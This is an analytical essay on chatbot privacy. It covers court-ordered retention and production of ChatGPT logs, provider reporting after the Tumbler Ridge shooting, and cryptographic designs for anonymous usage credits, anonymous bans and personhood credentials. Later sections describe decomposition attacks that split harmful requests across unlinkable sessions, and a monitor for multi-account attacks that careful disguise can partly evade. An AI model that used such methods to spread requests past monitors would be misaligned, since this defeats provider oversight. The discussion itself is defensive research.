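There is little public evidence that Chinese police have traced a chatbot user this way. None of the cases described here involves a repressive state using an AI account to find a named person, but these cases come mainly from companies and courts that publish their records. Police who can get account data quietly have no reason to announce it, so the lack of a well-documented case does not show that a Chinese activist would be safe.

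There is better evidence that Chinese police take an interest in critics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help discrediting Japan's prime minister. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations, and OpenAI interpreted those reports as signs of a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent.

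### When a lawsuit stops deletion

Private litigants can also affect what happens to a user's records. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they want to examine how ChatGPT used their work. They complained that OpenAI was destroying evidence by deleting conversations.

In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete, but OpenAI did not say whether it would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted from then on. The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

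If Joan had asked ChatGPT about a medical problem that June and deleted the chat, OpenAI would have had to keep it. She would have had no say, even though she had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention.

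OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still holds some data from April to September of that year. It says it no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also says that only a small legal and security team can open the rest, and only to meet legal obligations. Those obligations include search warrants, so this assurance would not obviously protect someone whose deleted chat the police wanted.

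The newspapers then asked for a sample of 120 million of the logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed that it search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and the district judge upheld her decision in January 2026, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

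The judges thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the newspapers could use what remained in the sample. OpenAI had compared the logs to secretly recorded phone calls in an earlier case. The district judge rejected the comparison because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, but that does little to show that they expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them.

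Two months later Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In a case brought by music publishers, a court also made Anthropic produce five million samples, each a single prompt with its answer. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI argued that whole conversations are more revealing than single exchanges, just as eavesdropping on a whole conversation is worse than overhearing a few seconds. OpenAI was right, because people often add personal details as a conversation goes on.

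In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them (Moreno, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, 2026). They also claim that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to a Russian news report (iXBT, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций*, 2026). In August OpenAI denied that it had broken the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

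The newspapers wanted text, and none of these orders required OpenAI to identify its users to them. Someone suing a particular person would want that information. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains that the Stored Communications Act limits the use of civil subpoenas to get chat logs from a provider. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before it discloses anything in a civil case, where legally possible and appropriate.

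Litigants can often get chats more easily from the user than from the provider. The law firm Katten's briefing *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that a person who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it for legal purposes. If Joan's former employer sued her, it could ask her for any relevant chats without contacting the provider. An anonymous account would not help her much, because the employer already knows her name and she would be legally required to hand over any relevant chats she could still open.

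### When a provider goes to the police

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed an account attributed to the shooter in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content but had not told the police. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the company said the material did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. The shooter later regained access with a second account.

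OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter in April regretting that nobody had alerted the authorities. British Columbia, a school district and private plaintiffs have sued him and the company. The province argues that OpenAI was negligent because it had detected conversations about violence and did not report them.

There is a strong case for reporting a user who threatens violence to the police. A chatbot provider may be the only one that has seen the threat, but it cannot find out whether the person owns a gun or has frightened their family, and the police can. Closing the account does not make the person less dangerous, and may take away the provider's best view of what they do next. A mistaken report may lead to an unpleasant visit, but a missed threat can lead to several deaths.

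A requirement that the danger be imminent also fits this kind of threat badly. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow disclosure without legal process in an emergency, which Anthropic defines as a risk of imminent physical harm or death. That standard suits someone who says they have just taken an overdose. But the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI closed the first account, and it would be hard to call an attack imminent that far ahead.

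The main argument against reporting more users is that threats are rare and violent conversations are common. Suppose a service has 800 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. Its system detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. (These are invented figures, and generous ones.) The share of flagged users who are dangerous is then

$$\frac{900}{900 + 800{,}000} \approx 0.0011$$

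or about one in 890. The other 889 would include novelists, people who play violent games and teenagers saying things they don't mean. Human reviewers could remove most of them, but only by reading a great many private conversations. They would still make mistakes, and a visit from armed police can itself be dangerous for someone with a mental illness.

Reporting could also discourage people from asking for help. A man frightened by his thoughts about hurting his wife may tell a chatbot what he would not tell a doctor, and a good answer might persuade him to see one. If he expects the chatbot's provider to call the police, he may tell nobody. The best rule probably would not require an attack to be imminent, but it would require signs of a real plan, such as a named target or an attempt to get a weapon, and a decision by a trained person.

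Knowing a user's legal name would save time in an emergency, but it would help less when the danger is months away. OpenAI could have reported the Tumbler Ridge conversations with whatever account details it had, and the police would have had time to trace the user. The failure was the decision not to report, which a real-name rule would not have changed. An identity check on each new account might still have made it harder for the shooter to return to the service.

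American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. They send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes them to the police. OpenAI says the reports may contain information about the user responsible. It made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Several reports can concern the same user, but far more cases evidently begin with a report from the provider than with a subpoena.

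Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the same period, 12,614 of them for files that matched known abuse images. A match is much stronger evidence than a violent conversation, which helps explain why providers can report abuse images routinely but have to judge whether to report threats.

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge have also made the shooter's conversations public. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused OpenAI's request to keep most of them under seal. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, the Stored Communications Act and privacy considerations in British Columbia. Corley allowed the parties to hide only instructions for making weapons and one person's name. She gave weight to the public's right to see court records and noted that much of the material had already appeared in the press.

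### Leaks and outside reviewers

A court order usually specifies an account and a period, but someone who finds an unprotected database can take everything in it. The Next Web's report of Persona's exposed files shows why users worry about Persona, which checks identities for many companies and would be a more valuable target than any one of them. The report does not establish that the files included anyone's passport.

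The harm from a leak depends largely on whether it connects names with conversations. If thieves copied Persona's records, they would learn that Joan had verified her identity for Anthropic, but not what she had asked Claude. If they copied her chats from Anthropic, they might have only a false name and a phone number. Keeping the two sets of records at different companies therefore gives her some protection. That protection is limited because Anthropic's staff can view Persona's records when they need to, and an attacker who took over the right employee's account might be able to see both.

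Outside reviewers create a similar risk without any break-in. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has yet tested the claim against OpenAI, but reporters have identified a Meta user from such chats.

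### What smaller records would have changed

If OpenAI had deleted the Maine suspect's chats within days, or stored them without any link to an account, it could not have told the agents which account wrote about Sherlock Holmes. This would probably have hurt the investigation very little, because the agents found him through his own remarks. A more careful suspect might have left them only the prompts, and in such a case OpenAI's records could be decisive.

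The newspapers suing OpenAI would have lost a good deal of evidence if the company had kept no logs, but none if it had kept the text and discarded the names. The preservation order also shows that a promise to delete data later is weaker than never storing it. Wang's two-page order suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule, but it didn't affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no logs of their prompts to preserve. A court might try to make a provider start recording those prompts, but that would be a much bigger demand than telling it to stop deleting data it already stores.

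The Tumbler Ridge case is the one where keeping less data could have done the most harm. If the provider had been unable to read the conversations, it would have had no warning to pass on, and the province would now have little evidence about how ChatGPT responded to a troubled user who identified herself as a minor. These records can be used to hold a company to account as well as its users. They would have kept much of that value without a legal name, since the warning was in the text and the police might have been able to find her from an IP address or phone number.

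Deleting identity documents quickly has much less of a downside. Once Persona has confirmed that Joan is an adult, it no longer needs her passport photograph. If Persona deletes the photograph within seven days, as OpenAI promises for age checks, then after that a thief cannot steal it and police cannot obtain it with a subpoena.

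## Can a provider limit and exclude abusers it cannot identify?

A provider that never collects a passport cannot leak it or hand it to the police, but it still has to limit how much each customer uses, refuse harmful requests, keep out people who repeatedly break the rules, and notice harm that someone has spread over many sessions.

Of the measures against abuse, refusing a single harmful request depends least on knowing who the user is. The classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application because of its text, and would presumably have blocked the same text from an anonymous user. If the model runs on sealed hardware and the provider cannot read prompts, the classifier has to run inside that hardware too.

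But refusing requests doesn't help a provider tell a security consultant from a criminal. An anonymous user can also keep rewording a refused request unless each attempt uses up money or another limited resource, or the provider can eventually block that user.

Blind tickets already limit volume, because each one works once. They suit chatbots less well, because translating two words may cost a fraction of a cent and a long research task far more. A newer design lets the customer pay once, make many unlinkable requests and get back whatever each request did not use.

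### Anonymous prepaid credits

*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, proposed such a system in 2026 for chatbots and other paid online services. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract, which is a program on the ledger, holds the customer's deposit and releases it under fixed rules. If Joan Petty used the system, it would work as follows.

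1. Joan's device picks a secret number and calculates a fingerprint of it with a hash function, which scrambles a number in a way nobody can practically reverse. She sends the contract $100 and the fingerprint, which the contract adds to a public list of depositors.
2. Her device numbers her requests 0, 1, 2 and so on. This number is the ticket index.
3. For each request, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that Joan's fingerprint is on the list, without showing which one it is, and that she has enough money left.
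4. She sends the prompt, the proof and a nullifier, a one-time value calculated from her secret and the ticket index. She also sends a pair of numbers that matter only if she cheats.
5. The provider checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its list of spent tickets. If the nullifier is new, the provider runs the model.
6. The provider works out what the request actually cost and signs a refund for the rest, which Joan's device stores.

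The proof that she has enough money is called a proof of solvency. If *i* is the ticket index, *C<sub>max</sub>* the most a request can cost, *D* the deposit and *R* the total of her refunds so far, it shows that

$$(i + 1) \cdot C_{max} \leq D + R$$

With a deposit of $100 and a maximum of $0.20 a call, Joan can make 500 calls before refunds. The 500th call has ticket index 499.

Refunds raise this limit. If each call costs five cents, she gets 15 cents back each time. After 500 calls she has $75 in refunds, enough to raise her limit to 875 calls. If every refund arrives before the next call, she can make 1,997 calls rather than 2,000, because the system requires 20 cents to be available before it accepts a request.

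Joan never sends the ticket index itself, because a provider that received index 412 and then index 413 could guess that both came from the same person.

Small mistakes in a design like this can undo its privacy. Crapis and Buterin also describe a version in which the provider updates an encrypted running total of refunds, so Joan's device doesn't have to store a growing number of them. A reader noticed that her device would send back the same encrypted total that the provider had just signed, and used this in a simulation to recover each user's whole chain of requests. Crapis then added a step that disguises the total each time.

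### What happens if Joan uses a ticket twice

Using a ticket twice produces the same nullifier twice, so the provider notices. The provider could reject the second request, but the system also reveals Joan's secret as a penalty. This technique, called a rate-limiting nullifier, works because two points determine a straight line.

Each ticket has its own line. The pair of numbers Joan sends with a request is one point on it, (*x*, *y*), where

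$$y = k + a \cdot x$$

Here *k* is her secret, *a* is a slope calculated from the secret and the ticket index, and *x* is a fingerprint of the prompt. If her secret is 17, the ticket's slope is 5, and the prompt's fingerprint is 3, then *y* is 17 + 5 × 3 = 32, and the provider receives the point (3, 32).

That point alone does not reveal the secret. A line with slope 1 and secret 29 also passes through it, as does one with slope 10 and secret 2. If Joan uses the same ticket for another prompt, whose fingerprint is 10, the provider also receives (10, 67). It can now calculate

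$$a = \frac{67 - 32}{10 - 3} = 5, \qquad k = 32 - 5 \times 3 = 17$$

A new ticket for the second prompt would have had a different slope. With a slope of 8, she would have sent (10, 97). The line through (3, 32) and (10, 97) gives a secret of about 4.1, which is wrong. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic on remainders, so the provider cannot find the secret by trying every possibility.

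Anyone who learns Joan's secret can claim her deposit. She may also lose her privacy, because her nullifiers all come from the same secret. A provider that kept its records could recalculate them, collect every request she made with that deposit, and find her fingerprint on the public list of depositors. Honest users are safe from this only if their software works properly. A phone restored from an old backup might lack a record of recently used tickets, reuse one, and accidentally reveal its owner's history.

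The credits limit spending rather than the number of people or accounts. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint would have cost at most 20 cents each, or about $3.2 million in total. A large AI company could afford that and spread the money over any number of deposits. Prepayment would at least have prevented resellers from paying with stolen cards.

One respondent to Crapis and Buterin questioned whether a paid service needs a rate limit, since more requests bring it more money. The respondent argued that a free service benefits much more from a deposit that spammers forfeit. This is right about spam, but a provider may lose more from a paying customer who copies its model than the customer pays in fees.

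### A stake the provider can destroy but not keep

The penalty for reusing a ticket does not apply to a customer who pays for every request but asks for help building a weapon. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, the policy stake, to penalize such requests. If the provider decides that a request broke its rules, it can have the contract burn the stake by sending it to an address from which nobody can recover it.

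The provider can't keep the burned money, so it can't profit directly by accusing innocent customers. The contract also records each burn on the public ledger with the nullifier of the offending request, so outsiders can count the burns.

The provider gives the contract a request's nullifier, and the contract is supposed to burn the sender's stake. But the design prevents anyone from matching a nullifier to a deposit, and Crapis and Buterin do not explain how the contract would find the right one. A possible fix would be to make every customer prove, with each new request, that none of her earlier nullifiers is on the list of burned stakes.

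Even if this worked, the provider alone would judge whether a customer had broken the rules. It would not profit from a false accusation, but it would still have little reason to be careful, because if it burned a novelist's stake over a question about poisons, it would lose nothing except perhaps a customer. Outsiders can see the number of burns but may not be able to tell whether they were fair. The provider may attach a reason or a hash of the evidence, but neither is compulsory, and a hash does not reveal the prompt. Publishing the prompt would let people judge, but might identify its author.

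The novelist would also find it hard to appeal. She could in principle use another zero-knowledge proof to show that the request was hers without giving her name, but the proposal includes no appeal procedure. Her best defence might be to send the chapter she was working on, which would probably identify her. Refunds raise a similar problem. A provider could overstate what a request cost, and another reply pointed out that an anonymous customer could not dispute this without revealing her identity.

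A policy stake acts as a fine, and its effect depends on the customer's wealth. Losing $50 might deter a student from trying to get around the safeguards, but a government's hackers would accept the loss and make another deposit.

### Public deposits and customers who punish themselves

The deposit may also identify the person who pays it. As a reply under *ZK API Usage Credits* points out, Joan's payment into the contract is public, and the exchange where she bought the digital currency has probably checked her identity. Anyone watching the ledger would know she was paying for private AI before she used it. As with blind tickets, the timing could also identify her if she started using the service soon after paying.

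The proposal's example uses USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, whose issuer can freeze funds. The same reply suggests hiding the deposit in a shielded pool, where observers cannot tell which money belongs to whom. Customers could then choose to prove their money was lawful without revealing which deposit was theirs.

A dishonest customer might also use the penalty to avoid paying. The provider collects its earnings from the contract only occasionally, since a ledger transaction for every request would be too slow and expensive. Suppose it collects after every ten requests. A customer could make nine, use a ticket twice to expose his own secret, and then use that secret to claim his deposit. If his claim reaches the contract before the provider's, he gets nine answers for free. One suggested remedy is to lock a forfeited deposit for a while, so that the provider can claim what it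 is owed first.

Buterin accepts that the credits are only part of a private service. He expects an intermediary to run the system and forward prompts to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which customers would have no reason to trust. Customers would therefore also need a mix network and a small model on their own device to remove personal details. He defends the credits by arguing that even if someone could use content and timing to link 80 per cent of a customer's requests, the other 20 per cent would stay anonymous.

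That is a reasonable argument for the privacy side of the design, but the abuse controls are less developed. Developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, built a demonstration of most of the proposal but left out the anonymous rate limiting and penalties. They said these would have made the demonstration more complex and slowed the proofs.

### Banning a user without learning who he is

A ban is meant to keep an abuser out, unlike a fine, which lets him pay and carry on. Banning an anonymous user is difficult because the provider often discovers the abuse after he has left. It has no account to close, and he has no reason to return to be punished.

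*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider can limit and exclude abusers it cannot identify. Each user's own device keeps a record of his standing that he cannot falsify. The paper's main example is anonymous editing on Wikipedia, but a chatbot provider could use the same method.

1. Ray's device stores his reputation scores and his recent usage. A server stores only a commitment, a sealed version that it cannot read but that prevents him from secretly changing the record.
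2. When Ray starts a conversation, his device proves that his reputation is good enough and that he is within his usage limit. It also gives the provider two callbacks, which are single-use instructions for changing his record. One adjusts his reputation and the other bans him.
3. A week later, a reviewer finds that someone used that conversation to write extortion letters. The provider posts the ban callback on a public bulletin board.
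4. Before Ray can start another conversation, his device must prove that it has recently checked the board, perhaps within the last 24 hours, and applied any callbacks meant for him. The ban sets his reputation to minus infinity, so he fails the test from then on.

Ray gains nothing by refusing to check the board, because he then cannot prove that he has checked it. The provider knows that whoever wrote the extortion letters can no longer use the service, but it does not learn his name or which other conversations were his. He may keep using the service for up to a day before the ban takes effect, and the provider can shorten this period by requiring more frequent checks.

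Earlier systems could also ban anonymous users. In some, users had to prove that they had not written any of the posts on a blocklist, which took longer as the list grew. In others, users had to account for only a fixed number of their latest actions, so the service had to limit how often people posted or sometimes halt all activity while moderators caught up. Shih and colleagues' system avoids both problems and allows milder penalties, such as probation or a lower daily limit. They report that the server needs less than four milliseconds to check a user, and that the user's device needs less than a second to produce the proof in realistic conditions.

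The method is not ready for a chatbot with millions of customers. The researchers' code release, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), warns that the code is full of security vulnerabilities and is only for testing performance.

*Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further for group messaging. A member can post under a new persona whenever she likes, and nobody can link her personas to one another. If she breaks the group's rules, the group can revoke her ability to post anonymously without finding out who she is. Thomas and colleagues built this into Signal and Slack and consider it efficient enough for real use. Much of the slow calculation happens in advance, so members don't wait for it each time they send a message.

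Most chatbots accept anyone, unlike a Slack workspace, which controls who can join. If Ray can open another account for free, he can return within minutes of being banned. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest two remedies. The service could check each person's identity once, when they join, without linking their later actions to it. Or it could give new accounts very little access and let them earn more.

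In their Wikipedia example, a user with a low reputation can make one edit a day and one with a better reputation can make ten. A limit of one chatbot request a day would badly obstruct a network of fraudulent accounts. If the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported had all stayed at that limit, their 16 million exchanges would have taken almost two years. But the same limit would make the chatbot nearly useless to honest newcomers, and a patient reseller could build up reputations before selling access.

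### One credential for each person

A provider could solve the problem of free new accounts by accepting only one account per person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The issuer might check people in person or rely on something they already have, such as a tax number.

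When Joan uses her credential with a chatbot, the credential produces a pseudonym that works only for that service. She gets the same pseudonym each time, so she can't open a second account with the same credential, and the provider can ban her by refusing that pseudonym. Every other service sees a different pseudonym. The design requires that nobody can trace her activity or connect her pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records.

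This protects her from companies that compare their records, but the chatbot provider can still link all her conversations under the one pseudonym. She would be better protected if she used the credential once to open the kind of account Shih and colleagues describe, then started each conversation without revealing which account was hers.

Personhood credentials would make networks of accounts harder to build, because 24,000 accounts would need thousands of real people's credentials. Adler and colleagues still expect criminals to steal credentials or buy them from their owners. The limit also applies to each issuer separately, so a provider that accepted five issuers might have to ban Ray five times. If lost credentials are too easy to replace, people can collect extra ones, but if they are too hard to replace, someone who loses a phone could lose access to important services.

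A corrupt issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist and sell them. The credentials would look valid to the chatbot provider, which could not trace how the issuer had approved them. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. A provider could also stop accepting the issuer's credentials, but that would shut out the honest users who hold them.

A government might instead force an issuer to act against someone. If the system works as Adler and colleagues require, the issuer could reveal that an activist had received a credential, but not which services she used or what she asked them. This is a substantial advantage over China's network ID, where the ministry processes each check. But the government could order the issuer to refuse her a credential, and if most chatbots required one, this might silence her as effectively as tracing her would. Several independent issuers would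 reduce this danger, though they would also let some people hold more than one credential.

The credential also makes mistaken bans more serious, because an innocent user cannot start again with a new account. Adler and colleagues say users should be able to find and understand a service's rules beforehand, but that will not help a novelist whose provider mistakes her chapter for abuse. She needs a ban that expires and a way to appeal it without giving her name.

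Some people would have no credential. About 850 million people lack an official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. The paper does not endorse any particular system, but lead authors Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, an existing proof-of-personhood system.

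### When the user's own device identifies her

All of these methods rely on Joan's device to follow the rules. In *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (2026), Kutyłowski and Sobolewski studied three variants of Privacy Pass, the family of token standards described earlier, and found that a dishonest device could secretly identify its user in each of them.

Joan's device chooses the random numbers that a blind token needs. An encrypted number looks random to anyone without the key, so a tampered device could encrypt Joan's account number and use the result in place of a random number. The token would work normally, but when Joan used it, an issuer with the key could decrypt her account number and link the token to her.

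An auditor could not detect the hidden message from the tokens or the messages between the device and the issuer, even with the issuer's private signing keys. A separate key decrypts the hidden message, and the issuer can deny that this key exists.

Kutyłowski and Sobolewski do not claim that anyone has altered Privacy Pass in this way, and their attack does not affect a user whose device runs honest software. Joan would struggle to confirm that her phone's software is honest. The phone may run an app whose code she can't read, or do the calculations in a sealed chip. Even if the app's code is public, the operating system could change what the app does.

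Trying to prevent abuse makes this problem worse. An adult could sell her age tokens to a teenager, so a careful issuer will want to tie them to her phone, usually by keeping them in secure hardware that she cannot inspect or modify. That hardware stops her from selling the tokens, but she also has to trust its maker not to hide her name in them.

A partial remedy is a watchdog, a separate program that changes the random values before they leave the device to destroy any hidden message. This works for the variant based on blind RSA signatures, but in the other two a hidden message can survive the changes. The issuer could also defeat a watchdog by requiring a secure connection directly to the device.

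Kutyłowski and Sobolewski suggest that the hidden channel could have a lawful use. Several independent organisations could each hold part of the decryption key and identify an abuser only if enough of them agreed. This would let police investigate serious crimes by anonymous users, and it would work with the existing standards. But every token would carry its owner's identity, and all users would depend on those organisations to refuse improper demands. A provider that adopted it should tell users plainly that they are pseudonymous, because someone could identify them.

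### Harm hidden in harmless requests

A provider can recognise some abuse only by looking at several requests together. Suppose a man is trying to find his former wife. On Monday he asks a chatbot when the late shift ends at a certain hospital. On Wednesday he asks which buses run from there to a particular suburb, and on Friday he asks for help writing a friendly note to a stranger's neighbours. If he uses an ordinary account, a reviewer who reads all three requests has good reason to worry.

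If an abuser's three requests are unlinkable, the provider sees three unrelated questions that might have come from a nurse's husband, a commuter and someone who has just moved house. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand people ask each question in a month. With accounts, the provider can search for anyone who asked all three. Without them, there are a billion ways to combine one request of each kind, and the provider cannot tell which three came from the same person. Refusing all three questions would stop him, but would also turn away nearly 3,000 people with ordinary reasons for asking.

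*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor for cyberattacks spread over many accounts. It groups related activity from different users and sends only suspicious groups to a language model for closer examination. The monitor caught more of this misuse, and caught it earlier, than a comparable monitor that examined each record separately. It also helped detect attempts to use several accounts to develop ways around a model's safeguards. But an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still complete part of the attack.

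Grouping similar requests works best when the subject is unusual. It would help less with the man looking for his former wife, because many people ask questions like his and his questions have little in common with one another. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that reliably stopping this kind of harm requires something beyond the requests, such as independent evidence that links them or a cost for each new identity.

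No one knows how often people abuse chatbots this way. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) notes that measuring it would require providers' private logs, and that anonymous sessions would leave gaps in any detection system. An anonymous service also tries not to create the logs that would show how much harm anonymity allows.

Callbacks could help a provider catch a little of the abuse that unlinkability hides. The provider could take one point off a user's reputation for each slightly suspicious request, and the user's device would have to add up the penalties even though the provider could not. This would catch someone who kept approaching the limits of what was allowed, but not the man looking for his former wife, because none of his questions would have lowered his reputation.

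A provider could also give each user a new pseudonym every day. It could then see patterns within each day but could not build up years of history. Someone who spread his questions over a week would escape notice, but doing so would slow him down. The table compares these methods on the four tasks.

| Method | Limit volume | Refuse one harmful request | Ban a repeat offender | Spot harm across sessions |
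|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads each prompt | No | Yes, with some errors | No | No |
| Anonymous prepaid credits | By money, not by person | No | No, he can make another deposit | No |
| Policy stake | Only by raising costs | No, it punishes afterwards | It fines him | No |
| Callbacks and personas | Yes, for each account | No | Yes, if new accounts are scarce | Only if each request looks suspicious |
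| Personhood credential | Yes, for each credential | No | Yes, unless he obtains another | Yes, within one service |
| Grouping similar requests from all users | No | No | No | Partly |

### Anonymous access to ordinary functions only

No method handles all four tasks, so a provider might combine the methods with the compromise described earlier. It would accept anonymous credits for ordinary functions and require identification only for dangerous ones, such as writing exploits.

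Adler and colleagues think the credentials they propose are less likely to exclude people if a service asks for them only for additional features and leaves the basic service open. The same reasoning applies more strongly to passports, which reveal much more about their holders.

The compromise requires identification where the other methods are weakest. Prepaid credits and bans can contain abuse that causes harm gradually, such as spam, because the provider has time to react. They don't work when a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, because a ban would come too late. The provider has to either refuse such requests from everyone or identify the user before answering.

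An anonymous service can limit abusers only if its safeguards hold. An anonymous user can test them repeatedly, and if each new identity is free, the provider can't stop him. A cautious provider could charge for each attempt, use callbacks to ban people who keep trying, and offer anonymous users a less capable model. The weaker model could reduce the damage when a safeguard fails, since the bird flu researcher whom Anthropic described got mainly clerical help from its weaker models. But it would also give a worse service to people who need anonymity, including the dissident who wants the best available advice on avoiding arrest.

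Requiring identification for dangerous functions would not stop people who do harm using only harmless ones, such as the man looking for his former wife. To catch him, the provider would have to link every user's everyday conversations, and even then it might not notice him.

Joan could keep a separate verified account for restricted work, but the provider could still connect her name to her anonymous questions if she bought anonymous credits while logged in to that account or pasted the same document into both services.

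## Can users be recognised after account data is removed?

Even if Joan never pastes the same document into both services, the provider might recognise her by what she writes about. The company running the model can normally still read her prompts when she uses a proxy or a blind ticket. If she used an ordinary account for a year before going anonymous, that company may also have that year's prompts to compare with her new ones.

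The closest test of this comparison is a 2026 study by Pham and colleagues. They used scrambled IP addresses and browser headers to identify which WildChat conversations belonged together, so that they could check whether an attacker who saw only the text would group them the same way.

### Matching anonymous prompts to old chats

The attacker in the study is a chatbot provider that runs its service honestly but wants to identify its anonymous users. It has old chats whose authors it knows. New chats reach it through a proxy that removes IP addresses, identities and timing. For each new chat, the provider has to decide whether a known user wrote it and, if so, which one.

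Pham and colleagues ran the attack on WildChat, which contains general conversations, and on SWE-Chat, which contains chats between programmers and coding assistants. After cleaning, SWE-Chat had 3,989 conversations from 146 users. The researchers deleted file paths, web addresses and GitHub usernames from the coding chats because these could have identified the author. They treated the newest quarter of each collection as anonymous and gave the attacker various portions of the older chats.

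The attacker had little text to work with. The median conversation contained 45 words from the user in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat, while the median post in an older collection of blogs had 335.

The most successful attacks generally used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, the model in this study, produces 3,072 numbers for each conversation. To compare two lists *a* and *b*, the attacker can measure the angle between them:

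$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A result closer to 1 means the texts are more alike. Suppose each list had only two numbers. Joan's old chat about a bakery's tax return is (3, 4), another user's old chat about marathon training is (4, −3), and a new anonymous chat about a café's payroll is (4, 3). The new chat scores 0.96 against Joan's and 0.28 against the other user's, so Joan is the attacker's best guess.

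When an attacker compares a conversation with old chats, one chat will always be the closest match, even if the conversation's real author never had an account. The attacker therefore rejects matches that fall below a confidence threshold. Pham and colleagues measure mistaken matches by the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unknown users whom the attacker wrongly matches to somebody in at least one conversation. A stricter threshold lowers this rate but also causes the attacker to miss more of the known users.

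At a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent, the attacker correctly attributed at least one conversation for about 50 to 75 per cent of the known users in the coding collection, compared with at most 5 per cent by random guessing. In WildChat, the attacker succeeded for up to about 10 per cent of known users, compared with at most 1 per cent by guessing.

The programmers were easier to recognise partly because each had nearly four times as many conversations as a WildChat user. Many had probably also returned to the same project in several conversations. An embedding cannot separate who is writing from what they are writing about, so a programmer who starts a new job might be much harder to recognise than these programmers were.

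### What the percentages mean

The study counts a known user as recognised if the attacker gets even one of her conversations right. This makes sense for privacy, because one correct match can expose a secret, but it produces much higher figures than a count of conversations would. Suppose the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of recognising Joan in any one conversation. If the chances are independent and she has 20 conversations, the chance that it recognises her at least once is

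$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

False acceptances add up in the same way, since one wrong match is enough to count an unknown user as accepted.

A 10 per cent false acceptance rate is also a problem for a provider that wants to act on a match, because most matches could be wrong. Suppose 100,000 people use a proxy and 10,000 of them have old chats with the provider. At the rates for WildChat, the provider would correctly recognise about 1,000 of the 10,000, but it would also wrongly match about 9,000 of the other 90,000 to someone else. Such a match might give an investigator a lead, but it would be very weak evidence of who wrote something.

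The attack weakened as the old chats aged. Pham and colleagues attribute this to changes in what people wrote, how they wrote it, and the proportion of users whom the attacker already knew. If Joan leaves a bakery for a law firm, her old questions about flour suppliers will be little help in recognising her new ones. The attack still did much better than guessing, and in one example it linked two WildChat conversations written five months apart among more than 40,000 candidates. A longer history did not necessarily help the attacker, because it also added more people to choose from.

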